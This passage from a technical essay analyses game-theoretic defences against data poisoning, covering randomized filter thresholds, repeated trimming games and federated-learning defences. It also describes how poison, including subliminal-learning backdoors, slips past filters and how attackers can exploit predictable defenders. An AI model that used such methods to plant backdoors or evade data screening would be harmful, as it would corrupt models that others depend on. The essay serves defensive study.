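Finally, the defender has to know E and Γ. Ou suggests that owners measure both by attacking their own models before deployment. Ou and Samavi took their estimates from experiments with a single known threshold, and they list this as a limitation.

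In the linear example, moderate errors in estimating c do limited harm. Suppose the defender believes c is 1 and draws thresholds accordingly. If c is really 2, the expected loss is 0.896 instead of the optimal 0.787, while the best single threshold would lose 1. If c is really 0.5, perhaps because there is twice as much poison as expected, the loss is 0.5 instead of 0.432, which is still no worse than the best single threshold chosen with exact knowledge of c.

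## Does randomizing the filter help in practice?

In the invented example with c = 1, randomizing cut the defender's loss by more than a third. The gains measured so far are much smaller. In 2019, Ou and Samavi of McMaster University tested mixed filters on a spam dataset, and Ou added more filters and a second dataset in a 2020 thesis. In the six cases where their algorithm recommended a mixture, it beat the best single filter by 0.1 to 1.3 percentage points.

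### The McMaster experiments

The model was a support vector machine. It learned to recognize spam in Spambase, a set of 4,601 emails, or to tell 1s from 7s in half of MNIST-1-7. The attacker controlled 20% of the training data. Each experiment had two stages:

1. The attacker learns the threshold of a single filter and puts all the poison just inside it. The experimenters repeat this for filters of different strictness and fit curves to the results, which gives estimates of E and Γ.
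2. The algorithm turns these curves into a mixture of thresholds. The attacker then plans a new attack against the mixture.

In some experiments the owner had no trusted data and fitted the filter to the whole poisoned training set. The score was accuracy on test data. In others the owner fitted the filter to a small clean set (676 emails or 1,366 digits) and used it to screen new data, about 22% of which was poison. The score was then accuracy minus the penalty of 0.2 points for each 1% of genuine new data the filter removed.

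The table covers the sphere filter and the ellipsoid filter, which is stricter in directions where genuine data vary little.

| Filter | Dataset | Clean starting set? | Best single filter | Mixture | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere | Spambase | no | 84.8 | 86.1 | 1.3 |
| Ellipsoid | Spambase | no | 88.3 | 88.8 | 0.5 |
| Sphere | Spambase | yes | 81.8 | 82.6 | 0.8 |
| Sphere | MNIST-1-7 | yes | 91.5 | 91.8 | 0.3 |
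| Ellipsoid | Spambase | yes | 86.2 | 86.3 | 0.1 |
| Ellipsoid | MNIST-1-7 | yes | 95.5 | 96.0 | 0.5 |

The algorithm returned a single threshold in the other four cases: the loss-based filter on both datasets, Curie on the digits, and the ellipsoid filter on the digits without a clean starting set.

Two thresholds were nearly as good as three. For the sphere filter without clean data, Ou and Samavi measured 85.6% accuracy with two and 86.1% with three.

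### How solid are the gains?

The Spambase test set has 1,381 emails, so the largest gain in the table amounts to about 18 emails. An accuracy near 85% on a test set of this size has a standard error of about 1 point. The error in the difference is probably smaller, since both filters face the same emails, but the tables give no error bars for the mixtures. (Ou did run the single ellipsoid filters ten times in the experiments without clean data, and plotted the spread.)

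The comparison also seems to favour the mixtures. The best single filters all removed 0%, 10% or 20% of the data, which suggests that Ou tried them in steps of 10 percentage points, while the algorithm could set a mixture's thresholds anywhere. For the ellipsoid filter on the digits, the mixture combines filters that remove 1.3%, 2.5% and 3.4% of the starting set, while the best single filter removes 10%. In the threshold game, a mixture lets through the same expected damage as its strictest filter would alone. A single filter at 3.4% should therefore be about as accurate as this mixture and lose only slightly more genuine data. Much of the half-point gain may come from the finer search rather than from randomizing.

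For the experiments with a clean starting set, Ou also reports accuracy and lost data separately, so the scores can be recalculated:

| Filter and dataset | | Accuracy | Genuine data removed | Printed score | Recalculated score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere, Spambase | single | 83.5% | 8.7% | 81.8 | 81.8 |
| | mixture | 82.7% | 0.89% | 82.6 | 82.5 |
| Sphere, MNIST-1-7 | single | 91.5% | 0.02% | 91.5 | 91.5 |
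| | mixture | 92.8% | 10.6% | 91.8 | **90.7** |
| Ellipsoid, Spambase | single | 88.8% | 8.7% | 86.2 | **87.1** |
| | mixture | 87.3% | 5.0% | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Ellipsoid, MNIST-1-7 | single | 99.5% | 19.9% | 95.5 | 95.5 |
| | mixture | 98.9% | 14.6% | 96.0 | 96.0 |

Two of the eight printed scores don't follow from the other figures, and correcting either one would make the single filter come out ahead. But the mistakes may be in the removal figures instead. The sphere mixture for the digits is listed as removing 10.6% of the genuine digits on average, yet it switches the filter off 83.8% of the time. Its two stricter filters would have to remove about 65% of the genuine digits to reach that average, although they were set to remove 27% and 31%. An average of 5% would be more plausible and would give the printed score.

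The other doubtful figure, 8.7%, matches the figure for the sphere filter on the same emails, so Ou may have copied it by accident. Ou writes elsewhere in the thesis that ellipsoid filters about this strict lose 15–20% of the genuine data, and a loss of 13% would give the printed 86.2. Both comparisons may therefore be correct, but it would be unwise to rely on them.

In three of the four pairs, the mixture is less accurate than the single filter and wins only because it keeps more genuine data, so the result depends on the penalty of 0.2 points. With the sphere filter on Spambase, the mixture is 0.8 points less accurate but keeps another 7.8% of the genuine emails, so it wins only if the penalty is above about 0.1. With a lower penalty, the algorithm would have produced a different mixture, which might also have won, but nobody has tested this.

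The equilibrium probabilities suggest why the gains are so small. The probability of drawing the loosest filter equals the damage that gets past the strictest filter divided by the damage that gets past the loosest. For the sphere filter on Spambase, the loosest filter removes almost nothing and has a probability of 86.6%. So according to the fitted curves, even the strictest filter in the mixture reduces the damage by only 13%, and no mixture of such filters can do much better.

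Changing the scoring rule helped far more than randomizing the filter. With a clean starting set, the best single sphere filter scored 81.8 on Spambase. Mixing sphere filters raised the score to 82.6, while using the best single ellipsoid filter instead raised it to 86.2.

### Random thresholds for detecting attacks

Researchers have also studied random thresholds for detecting attacks on running systems. Lisý and colleagues used curves measured from a real network intrusion detector, which show how many attacks it catches at each rate of false alarms. They assigned losses to false alarms and missed attacks, and calculated the equilibria. On average over 34 curves, randomizing reduced the defender's losses by 9% if both sides chose simultaneously, and by 15% if the defender committed to a mixture of thresholds first. These reductions are relative to the best single threshold against an attacker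 who adapts.

These percentages look larger than the McMaster gains partly because they are relative. The best McMaster result, a rise in accuracy from 84.8% to 86.1%, removes about 9% of the model's errors.

In one example, the defender uses the threshold that would be best without adaptive attackers 54% of the time, but 13.5% of the time uses one so strict that nearly 80% of harmless activity sets off an alarm. Against this randomized threshold, the attacker attacks with less than half the intensity they would use against a fixed one. The defender's losses in the model include these false alarms, but the staff who have to inspect them might still object.

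Part of this benefit comes from deterrence. An intruder who is caught loses an IP address, and Lisý and colleagues found that with a high enough penalty the attacker may stop attacking. A poisoner whose examples are filtered out usually loses nothing, so a random filter can push the poison inward but can't make the attacker give up. The 15% figure is therefore probably a poor guide to data poisoning.

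Dritsoula and colleagues give an example of how randomizing deters an attacker. An attacker can hit a server up to 100 times and gains 1 for each hit, but loses 120 if detected. The defender picks a threshold on the number of hits at random, giving each threshold in the middle of the mixture a probability of 1/120. In that range, one more hit earns the attacker 1 but also adds 120 × 1/120 = 1 to the expected penalty, so the attacker has no reason to make it.

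They also point out that the mixture limits the expected loss even if the attack is an automated script not tuned to this defender. But if the script is predictable, the defender could do better by first learning its pattern.

*Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) similarly finds that the defender can choose at random among a simple family of threshold rules and lose nothing by ignoring all other classifiers. All this work supports randomizing in theory, but the benefit is calculated from assumed payoffs. None of these studies deployed a random threshold and observed how real attackers responded.

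### One draw for one expensive model

An expected gain means little to someone who trains a single costly model. Ou responds that many owners keep retraining their models on new data, so they have reason to care about the average. This argument is reasonable for a spam filter, but less so for a large language model that a company trains once or twice a year.

Randomizing can carry considerable risk. For the ellipsoid filter on Spambase without clean data, the loosest filter in the mixture removes 3% of the data and is chosen 42.6% of the time. Poison placed just inside that filter survives only when it is chosen, but the equilibrium condition implies that the poison then does about 2.3 times the average damage. In return, randomizing raises average accuracy by only half a point.

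The owner also has to measure E by attacking their own model at many thresholds, and each measurement requires new poison and a new training run. This takes little compute for a support vector machine trained on a few thousand emails. For a large model, the owner would have to experiment on smaller ones and hope that the results carry over. The results might carry over for some backdoors, since Souly and colleagues found that about the same number of documents worked at every model size they tested. They are less likely to carry over for indiscriminate attacks, because Halder and colleagues found that the relation between poison and damage changes with model size.

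Even a careful owner can measure E only for their own attack. If real attackers have a better method, the true E is higher, and the mixture is optimal for the measured E rather than the true one. The linear example in the previous section suggests that moderate errors of this kind are tolerable, but the gains at McMaster were so small that even a moderate error could cancel them.

### Mixing weak filters

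Randomizing the filter doesn't help if its scoring rule can't separate poison from genuine data. Ou concedes this and gives the example of a classifier that looks for cats. Pictures without cats vary so much that almost anything would pass as one, so a filter based on distance has little basis for telling poison from genuine data. The owner needs to find a capable filter before working on its threshold.

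Curie failed on Spambase because spam and legitimate emails ended up mostly in one cluster. Curie therefore also penalized genuine emails for having neighbours with a different label. A filter strict enough to stop the attack removed 88% of the new genuine emails. Ou didn't calculate a mixture of thresholds for this case, because each threshold would have either let the poison through or thrown away most of the data.

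*Phantom Transfer* describes poison that may defeat filtering more generally. It builds on *subliminal learning*, in which a model picks up traits from another model's outputs that seem unrelated to those traits. The attack survived 11 defenses that work on the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. Even a defender who knew exactly how the attacker had made the poison could not filter it out.

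In the threshold game, this means the poison survives every filter the defender would be willing to use. Randomizing among those filters doesn't reduce the damage, and the defender still loses clean data. *Phantom Transfer* recommends that owners also inspect the model's internals and audit it after training.

An owner could instead randomize among different scoring rules, hoping that poison designed to evade one will be caught by another. This might work against an attacker who can evade only one rule at a time, but not against attacks like Koh and colleagues', which evade five at once.

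### Could a deterministic rule do as well?

The mixture beats the best single threshold, but a more elaborate rule might do as well without randomness.

*Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020) studies a related problem, evasion attacks on finished models. It proves that, in its model, for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier does better in the worst case. In its illustration, eight attacks succeed against the original classifier. Retraining the classifier on altered inputs prevents five of them but makes four new ones possible, for a total of seven. Choosing randomly between two classifiers lowers the average to 6.5, since an attack that works against one may fail against the other.

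This theorem leaves open whether randomizing the filter helps against poisoning. An evasion attack on a single input either succeeds or fails, but poison can shift w by any amount, and the defender can reduce the shift by giving suspicious examples less weight instead of removing them.

In the earlier game with a loose and a strict filter, the best mixture used the strict filter 60% of the time and had an expected loss of 5.8. If damage is proportional to weight, the defender can get the same loss without randomizing, by keeping every example but giving only 40% of the normal weight to those that the strict filter would remove. Far poison then does 0.4 × 10 = 4 points of damage, and near poison still does 4. Down-weighting clean examples adds 0.6 × 3 = 1.8, so the total is 5.8 against either kind of poison.

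But now the loss is 5.8 every time, whereas the mixture had a 12% chance of a loss of 10. The defender can also publish the weights, because there is no random draw to hide. For someone training a single expensive model, this seems clearly better.

The same works for a full range of thresholds, if each example at distance r gets the weight P(t ≥ r), which is the probability that the mixture would have kept it. The result depends on how damage grows with the amount of surviving poison:

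- **In proportion.** Weighting and randomizing give the same expected loss.
- **Faster than in proportion.** Weighting is better. In the model where w is an average, with ε = 0.03 and poison at distance 10, a coin toss between keeping and removing the poison raises the squared error by 0.042 on average. Giving the poison half weight raises it by only 0.022.
- **Slower than in proportion.** Randomizing is better. Suppose a backdoor needs 250 documents and the attacker has planted 1,000. At half weight, they might still count for about 500, and the backdoor always works. If the defender tosses a coin and removes either all of them or none, it works half the time.

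The McMaster experiments compared mixtures only with filters that either keep or drop each example. Comparing mixtures with weighting would give better evidence of whether the randomness itself is useful.

### Does the learner need secret random bits?

Learning theorists have asked whether any learner, with or without a filter, needs randomness to withstand poisoning. Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning*, study an attacker who sees the whole training set and one test example. The attacker may alter a share s of the training examples to make the learner get that test example wrong.

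Whether randomness helps depends on whether any of the rules available to the learner classifies everything correctly. If one does, the learner doesn't need randomness. Chornomaz and colleagues cite a 2022 proof by Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues that a deterministic learner can then achieve the best possible error, which is proportional to d × s. Here d is the *VC dimension*, a measure of how flexible the learner's set of rules is.

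Hanneke and colleagues showed that when no rule is perfect, as is usual with real data, an attacker can push the error of any deterministic learner close to 100% with a small share of poisoned data. To see why, suppose that the training data are 10,000 tosses of a fair coin and the learner has to predict the next one. On clean data, a learner that predicts whichever side came up more often would be wrong half the time, and no learner can do better.

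If the attacker knows how the next toss will land and can alter 1% of the earlier ones, the learner is almost always wrong. When the next toss will be heads, the attacker changes up to 100 heads to tails. The original number of heads is rarely above 5,100, so this makes tails the majority about 98% of the time.

A learner can defend against the attack by following the majority of 101 randomly chosen tosses. On average, the attacker has altered only about one of these, which changes the majority only when the count is nearly tied. The learner is now wrong about 58% of the time.

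Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody used random subsamples like this in 2021, Chornomaz and colleagues report, to show that learning remains possible if the share of poison shrinks towards zero as the dataset grows. For a share that doesn't shrink, Chornomaz and colleagues use a different method. When the learner has a finite set of rules, it picks one at random, with probability proportional to:

e^(−λ × the rule's error on the training data)

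Altering a share s of the data changes each rule's training error by at most s, so it changes the probability of choosing that rule by a factor of at most e^(2λs). A higher λ makes accurate rules more likely but gives the attacker more influence. (If the set of rules is infinite, the learner first picks a finite selection that approximates it.) With a suitable λ, the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule by roughly √(ds), and provably no learner can do substantially better. Collecting more data doesn't remove this excess if the attacker can keep altering the same share.

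The guarantee has limited practical value for now. The proved bound on the excess error is 36 × √(ds) × ln(e/(ds)), which is below 100% only if d × s is less than about four in a million. In the McMaster experiments the attacker controlled 20% of the data, so the theorem gives no useful bound there. A tighter proof might lower the constant.

The learner in the coin example must keep its random choices secret, because an attacker who knows which 101 tosses it will use can change 100 of them and fully control the prediction. Chornomaz and colleagues prove that secrecy is unnecessary if the learner uses its randomness differently.

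The learner computes the probability q that a random subsample would have a majority of heads, instead of picking one subsample. It then draws a random number u between 0 and 1, which the attacker may see, and predicts heads if u is at most q. With clean data q is about 0.5. The attacker can lower it to about 0.42, but no further, even knowing u. If the next toss is heads, the learner is wrong whenever u is above 0.42, which is 58% of the time, the same as when the subsample was secret.

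Revealing a threshold drawn from a mixture can still be unsafe, because the attacker could respond by moving all the poison just inside it, much as the attacker in the coin example could concentrate on the 101 tosses. By the theorem, a learner with the same guarantee exists, but the owner would have to build it by combining the predictions from many possible draws. For a filter, that could mean training a separate model at each threshold in the mixture.

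## What changes when data arrives in rounds?

The courier firm in the earlier example trains once, but a real firm would get new records every week and keep updating w. The firm could then learn from which of last week's records looked suspicious, and the attacker could learn from how the quoted delivery times had moved. The firm could also punish an attack by filtering more strictly the following week. Kloft and Laskov's detector for web requests also learned over time, but its threshold never changed in response to what the attacker did.

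### Soft and hard play

*Interactive Trimming against Evasive Online Data Manipulation Attacks* (Fu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) studies a collector who gathers the same amount of data in every round and trims whatever lies beyond a threshold. After each round, the collector posts the surviving data on a public board. All the poison comes from attackers who work together, like the machines in a botnet. They can read the board, so they know the last threshold, and they know how the collector measures data quality.

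Each side can play soft or hard. A soft attacker puts poison near the genuine data, and a hard one puts it far out. A soft collector trims loosely, and a hard one trims strictly. Fu and colleagues assume that hard poison costs the collector more than strict trimming does, and that both cost far more than soft poison or loose trimming. Here is an example with invented numbers:

| | Soft attacker | Hard attacker |
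|---|---|---|
| **Soft collector** | collector loses 3, attacker gains 2 | collector loses 11, attacker gains 10 |
| **Hard collector** | collector loses 8, attacker gains 0 | collector loses 8, attacker gains 0 |

If the attacker and collector play only once, the attacker never does worse with hard poison, so the collector trims strictly and loses 8. Both would do better with soft poison and loose trimming. Fu and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, but here only the attacker is tempted to deviate, because a collector who expects soft poison already prefers to trim loosely.

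When data arrives in rounds, the collector can threaten to trim strictly in later rounds if the attacker plays hard now. The threat works only if nobody knows which round is the last. If both sides know that the game ends after round 20, the attacker will play hard in that round because no punishment can follow. The collector will therefore trim strictly in round 20 whatever happens in round 19, so the attacker has no reason to play soft in round 19 either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

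### When does the attacker comply?

Under the rule that Fu and colleagues call Tit-for-tat, the collector starts with a loose threshold and switches permanently to a strict one if the quality of a round's data falls too far below a reference level. Game theorists usually call this a grim trigger. In ordinary tit-for-tat, a player copies the opponent's last move, so the collector would loosen the threshold again after the attacker returned to soft play. The threat to switch is credible because strict trimming is the collector's best response to an attacker who is expected to play hard.

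The collector can't always tell what the attacker did. Fu and colleagues are interested in systems where users add random noise to their own data to protect their privacy, which makes the measured quality fluctuate. Let p be the probability that a hard attack passes as compliance, and let d be the value today of a gain of 1 in the next round. An attacker who plays hard gains G per round until the collector notices, and one who complies gains δ less but can continue indefinitely:

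- Complying is worth (G − δ) / (1 − d).
- Playing hard is worth G / (1 − dp).

The attacker therefore complies if:

δ < (d − dp) / (1 − dp) × G

With d = 0.9 and p = 0.5, the limit is 0.45/0.55 = 0.82 of G. The limit falls if the attacker is impatient or the collector is easily fooled:

| Value of the next round, d | Chance that a hard attack passes, p | Largest δ, as a share of G |
|---|---|---|
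| 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.47 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| any | 1 | 0 |

Fu and colleagues set G to the average of the two players' gains from cooperation because they assume the players' positions are symmetric. The positions in the invented example are not symmetric, so it makes more sense to use the attacker's own payoffs. The attacker gives up 8 out of 10 by playing soft, a ratio of 0.8, which is just under the limit of 0.82. Complying is worth 20 in total, compared with 18.2 for playing hard.

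This margin can disappear if the collector sometimes punishes a compliant attacker by mistake, which the formula assumes never happens. If noise triggers the punishment in 2% of rounds, complying is worth only 16.9, and the attacker plays hard. The collector can avoid false alarms by tolerating larger drops in quality, but an attacker who knows the tolerance can lower quality by that full amount in every round.

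### The Elastic rule

Fu and colleagues concede that under Tit-for-tat, noise will eventually end the cooperation. Their Elastic rule is meant to replace the permanent punishment with a temporary one that depends on the last attack. In the experiments, they measure positions as percentiles of the data and use these rules:

next threshold = t\* + k × (r − 1 − t\*)

next poison position = t\* − 3 + k × (t − t\*)

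Here t\* is a reference threshold, t and r are the last threshold and poison position, and k is the strength of the response. At k = 0 the collector keeps the threshold at t\*. At k = 1 the collector trims one point inside the last poison position, much like the best responses that produced the endless cycle in the single-round game. Values of k between 0 and 1 dampen the cycle. At k = 0.5 the threshold settles 2.7 points below t\* and the poison settles 4.3 points below t\*.

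As printed, this is an odd punishment, because the filter becomes looser after a more extreme attack. Suppose t\* is the 90th percentile and k = 0.5. After poison at the 90th percentile, the next threshold is 89.5, but after poison at the 99th it is 94. An attacker could let the filter catch one round's poison at the 99th percentile and then put the next round's at the 93rd, which a fixed threshold of 90 would have caught.

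Fu and colleagues also report that the stronger response, k = 0.5, has a lower cost per round than k = 0.1, but they seem to have swapped the two columns of their cost table. Multiplying each reported cost by the number of rounds gives a distance of about 3.04 points for k = 0.5 and 4.33 for k = 0.1. Calculating the distances from the rules gives about 4.33 points for k = 0.5 and 3.04 for k = 0.1.

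### Do the adaptive rules work?

Fu and colleagues tested the rules on Control, a dataset of 600 examples in six classes, with an attack ratio of 0.4. They trained a support vector machine on the data that survived each rule:

| Defense | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No poison | 96.8% |
| No filter | 95.5% |
| Static threshold, poison placed at random in the top tenth | 95.1% |
| Static threshold, poison placed just inside it | 94.9% |
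| Tit-for-tat | 96.1% |
| Elastic, k = 0.1 | 95.6% |
| Elastic, k = 0.5 | 95.7% |

The differences are small. Even if all 600 examples counted towards the score, Tit-for-tat would beat no filter by fewer than four examples, and the weaker Elastic rule would beat no filter by less than one. In clustering tests, not filtering worked best at poison levels of 1% or less, and the adaptive rules had a clear advantage only at levels of 20% to 50%.

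The attacker's behaviour also differs between the rows. Against the worst static threshold, the attacker knows the threshold and puts the poison one point inside it. Against the adaptive rules, the attacker follows the strategy the theory prescribes, and Fu and colleagues assume that Tit-for-tat never ends early. So the adaptive rules may score higher only because they face a gentler attacker. The clustering games lasted 20 rounds, and if the players had known this, the threat would have failed by backward induction from the last round.

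In one further test the attacker does depart from the prescribed strategy, and Fu and colleagues conclude that this lowers the attacker's gain. But they measured how much of the surviving data was poison, not how much damage it did. Under the Elastic rule, that share rose from 14% with a fully compliant attacker to 23% with one who never complied. Tit-for-tat also punished the wrong attacker sooner. It ended cooperation after 13 rounds on average with the compliant attacker, and after 25 with the other. (The test supposedly lasted 20 rounds.)

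### Why would an attacker cooperate?

The deal depends on whether the attacker gains when genuine data is lost. Fu and colleagues describe the damage from poison as zero-sum, but they count trimmed genuine data as a loss to the collector and not as a gain to the attacker, so the whole game is general-sum. If the attacker did gain from that loss, as Ou assumes, they would get 3 from soft play and 8 from strict trimming, so the collector's threat to trim strictly would reward them. The game would also be zero-sum, and the two sides would have no reason to cooperate because no outcome of a zero-sum game is better for both than another.

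That attitude did not affect the equilibria of the single-round threshold game, but it matters when the game is repeated, because poison added in one round can change how much genuine data the collector discards in later rounds.

Fu and colleagues' model may fit some attackers, such as a seller who wants to keep a product's rating slightly too high. The seller gains from every round and so has a reason to avoid a crackdown. But a saboteur would welcome the collector throwing away good data, and an attacker who needs to plant a backdoor only once doesn't care about future rounds. Independent attackers are also harder to deter than a botnet, because one who attacks aggressively gets the whole benefit, while strict trimming hurts them all.

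Fu and colleagues justify their rules with the *principle of least action*, which physicists use to predict how objects move. They treat each player's accumulated payoff as a position and the round number as time, and take as an axiom that the game follows the path the principle predicts. From this they derive that payoffs grow at a constant rate in equilibrium, and that under the Elastic rule the payoffs oscillate like two weights joined by a spring.

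But players choose their moves to increase their own payoffs, and Fu and colleagues don't show that such choices minimize "action". The spring result also seems to contain a sign error, because under the printed formula the gap between the two payoffs should grow exponentially instead of oscillating. These problems don't affect the experiments, whose rules don't use the physics, but they mean there is no proof that either player would want to follow those rules.

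### Misleading a defender who learns

A defender who gives up on cooperation could use whichever filter has worked best so far, a method called *follow-the-leader*. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (2026) shows how an attacker can exploit this method in a related game about protecting targets. The attacker plans a sequence of attacks that keeps two of the defender's options nearly tied, so that the defender keeps picking the wrong one. The defender's regret relative to the best single option then grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

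In the earlier game with a loose and a strict filter, the defender lost 10 to far poison with the loose filter and 3 with the strict one, and lost 4 and 7 to near poison. An attacker who can predict the defender's next filter uses far poison against the loose filter and near poison against the strict one. If the defender uses the loose filter in three of ten rounds, the attacker makes three far attacks and seven near ones, and the defender loses an average of (3 × 10 + 7 × 7) / 10 = 7.9 per round. Against the same ten attacks, a defender who used either filter throughout would have lost an average of 5.8.

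The defender would have done better to ignore earlier rounds and draw independently from the 60/40 mixture each time. The expected loss then stays at 5.8, whatever the attacker has learned about previous draws.

### Hiding in privacy noise

Noise can help an attacker more directly, by making false reports look normal. *Defending Data Poisoning Attacks in DP-Based Crowdsensing* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies *crowdsensing*, in which many people's phones report measurements such as local sound levels. A server combines the reports and gives more weight to people who usually agree with the others. Honest users add random noise to their reports to provide *differential privacy*, which limits what anyone can infer about a single person's data. The attacker sends false reports that are slightly shifted but look as if they contain the same random noise.

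The defender moves first by guessing how malicious reports are distributed. Each user then gets a score:

score = sum over the user's reports y of log( m(y) / h(y) )

Here m(y) is the probability density of y under the defender's guess, and h(y) is its density for honest users. The defender drops users whose scores are too high. The attacker knows the guess and chooses false reports that shift the results as far as possible while keeping both the expected score and the difference from honest noise below set limits. The damage is largest when the limit on the score is moderate, because false reports do little harm under a very low limit and the defender catches them under a very high one.

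This is a zero-sum game with a single round. Only the calculation repeats, improving the defender's guess and the attacker's reply in turn until neither changes much. The result is a local solution, so a very different attack might do more damage.

Zheng and colleagues measure damage as the sum of the squared shifts in the server's results. On simulated data with strong privacy noise, the attack did about 109 units of damage without the defense, and the defense removed 54 of them. On a real dataset of 30 people rating emotions in 700 texts, the defense removed 182 units. They once attribute the 182 to the simulated data, which must be a slip because it exceeds the total damage there.

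### Many devices, one model

In *federated learning*, many devices train one model without sharing their data. In each round, a server sends out the current parameters w, each device trains on its own examples, and the server averages the changes that the devices send back. An attacker who controls some devices can poison their data or send harmful changes. The server never sees the examples, so the defender has to filter or weight the devices' changes instead. The vehicle network of Sagduyu and colleagues works this way, but in their game each side decides only once whether to act.

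*FedGame* (Jia, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) solves a new zero-sum game in every round. The server first averages the changes from all devices, including compromised ones, and searches the resulting model for a likely backdoor trigger. It then adds this trigger to clean images and checks how often each device's model gives the answer that the attacker seems to want. The more often a device's model does so, the less weight the server gives that device. Poisoning more of the compromised devices' data strengthens the backdoor but lowers their weight, so the attacker chooses how much to poison with both effects in mind.

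The defense worked well in tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, with six of ten devices compromised. One attack succeeded 8.9% of the time, about the same as on an unattacked model, compared with over 98% against six other defenses. Accuracy on ordinary images was 74.8%, compared with 81.1% for plain averaging without an attack. The server needed some clean images, but pictures of traffic signs worked almost as well as photos like those in CIFAR-10.

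The attacker in this game, however, has the strange goal of maximizing the device's weight plus the share of poisoned data. By default the two count equally, so an attacker who poisons nothing and keeps full weight scores the same as one who poisons everything and gets no weight, and neither plants a backdoor. Jia and colleagues also leave an attacker's long-term goals to future work, so their attacker wouldn't hold back now to do more damage later.

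*StratFL* (Twarakavi and Nadendla, 2026) models a more patient attacker, who wants to do damage over many rounds without losing the server's trust. Neither side sees the other's moves, so each estimates them from the last five rounds. The server uses 1,000 private test images to check whether each device's model improves on the previous shared model, and adjusts the device's weight accordingly. In tests on handwritten digits with ten devices, accuracy stayed above 99% with up to seven devices compromised. Under two standard defenses, based on medians and trimmed averages, accuracy fell to 10% with five compromised.

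These tests may not have been very demanding. A compromised device multiplies its honest change by 1 − 2a, where the attacker chooses a between 0 and 1. The attacker starts at a = 0.5, which makes the change zero, and then adjusts a in small steps. The tests also don't include an attacker who behaves honestly for 30 rounds to earn trust and then attacks, although this kind of threat motivates the paper.

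Punishing individual devices has an advantage over strict trimming, which also discards honest people's data. In *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues (2026) track each device's reputation, reward honest participation and penalize malicious behaviour.

### Practising against simulated attackers

A defender can also plan for the whole of training instead of one round at a time. *A First Order Meta Stackelberg Method for Robust Federated Learning* (2023) introduced a way to do this, with the defender as leader, and Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Stackelberg Game*, developed it further. It works as follows:

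1. Before training, the defender builds a simulation of the devices. For CIFAR-10, the defender needs only 200 real images and uses a generative model to make more.
2. Simulated attackers of several types learn by trial and error to beat the current defense.
3. The defender trains a policy that chooses three settings in each round, which control how the server combines the changes and cleans up the final model.
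4. During real training, the policy continues to adapt to the attacks it meets.

If θ stands for the policy's parameters and J for its total reward, the defender chooses θ to maximize:

average over attacker types of J(θ + η∇J)

The term η∇J is a small step that adapts the defender's policy after the defender has observed the attacker. The defender therefore wants a policy that is easy to adapt to any of the attackers, even if it isn't the best policy against any of them before that step. Each simulated attacker plays its best response to the adapted policy.

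Li and colleagues tested a simpler version, trained against attackers who don't adapt, on CIFAR-10 with 100 devices. In the table, "sabotage" is an attack on overall accuracy, and the backdoor's trigger is split among several devices. The fixed defense combines two existing methods, which they tuned by hand. Each cell gives accuracy on ordinary images, followed by the backdoor's success rate:

| Attack | Plain averaging | Fixed defense | Adaptive policy |
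|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% / 10.0% | 71.0% / 10.6% | 70.5% / 10.0% |
| Sabotage | 11.2% / 11.7% | 70.8% / 10.4% | 71.1% / 3.7% |
| Split backdoor | 70.1% / 78.2% | 66.2% / 99.5% | 67.0% / 28.4% |
| Both | 11.2% / 18.2% | 60.3% / 84.2% | 69.3% / 21.4% |

The policy did much better against the combined attack, but it had been trained against both of these attacks. When Li and colleagues tested an attacker that learned and adapted, this simpler version adjusted slowly on handwritten digits and failed to adjust on CIFAR-10. The full version, which had been trained against adaptive attackers, adjusted quickly. It also worked against a sabotage attack it had not been trained on, so the training seems to carry over to some new attacks.

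The method carries over less well to backdoor attacks. When the defender had to guess the trigger, an adaptive backdoor attack still succeeded nearly 50% of the time at the end of training. Trying to reconstruct the trigger during training reduced the damage. The proof that the method finds an approximate equilibrium also assumes that whatever helps the attacker hurts the defender, which is true of sabotage but usually not of backdoor attacks.

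## What if the defender does not know the attacker's aim?

Li and colleagues trained their defense against several simulated attackers because a model's owner rarely knows which kind they will face. A zero-sum model excludes this uncertainty, because a defender who knows their own losses also knows what the attacker wants. The courier firm made this assumption and expected a false record of 20 minutes, but a rival with a different aim entered 40.

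A *Bayesian game* replaces the single opponent with several possible *types*, each with its own payoffs. The attacker knows their own type, but the defender knows only the probability of each. In a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, every type plays its best response to the defender, and the defender plays the strategy with the lowest average loss across the types.

Take the earlier game with a loose and a strict filter, where the strict filter removes far poison and costs 3 points in lost genuine data. Call the original attacker, whose far poison does 10 points of damage and whose near poison does 4, the saboteur. Now add a fraudster, who only wants the model to approve one sort of false claim. The fraudster's far poison does 5 points of damage and their near poison does 4. If each type responds as well as it can, the defender's expected losses are:

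| How often the defender filters strictly | Loss to the saboteur | Loss to the fraudster | Average if 20% of attackers are saboteurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 10 | 5 | 6.0 |
| 20% | 8.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 5.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Always | 7 | 7 | 7.0 |

A defender who thinks there is a 20% chance of facing the saboteur should filter strictly 20% of the time. This lowers the average loss by 0.4 compared with the 60% mixture, but the defender gives up the guarantee of losing no more than 5.8 to either type. The 60% mixture is better if the real chance of a saboteur is above 30%.

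### A threshold game with several attackers

In *A Bayesian Nash equilibrium-based moving target defense against stealthy sensor attacks*, Umsonst, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2021) solve a game of this kind for industrial control systems, where the attacker targets sensors, not training data. A detector compares each sensor reading with a prediction and raises an alarm if the difference is above a threshold. The attacker falsifies the readings to push the plant into a harmful state without setting off the alarm.

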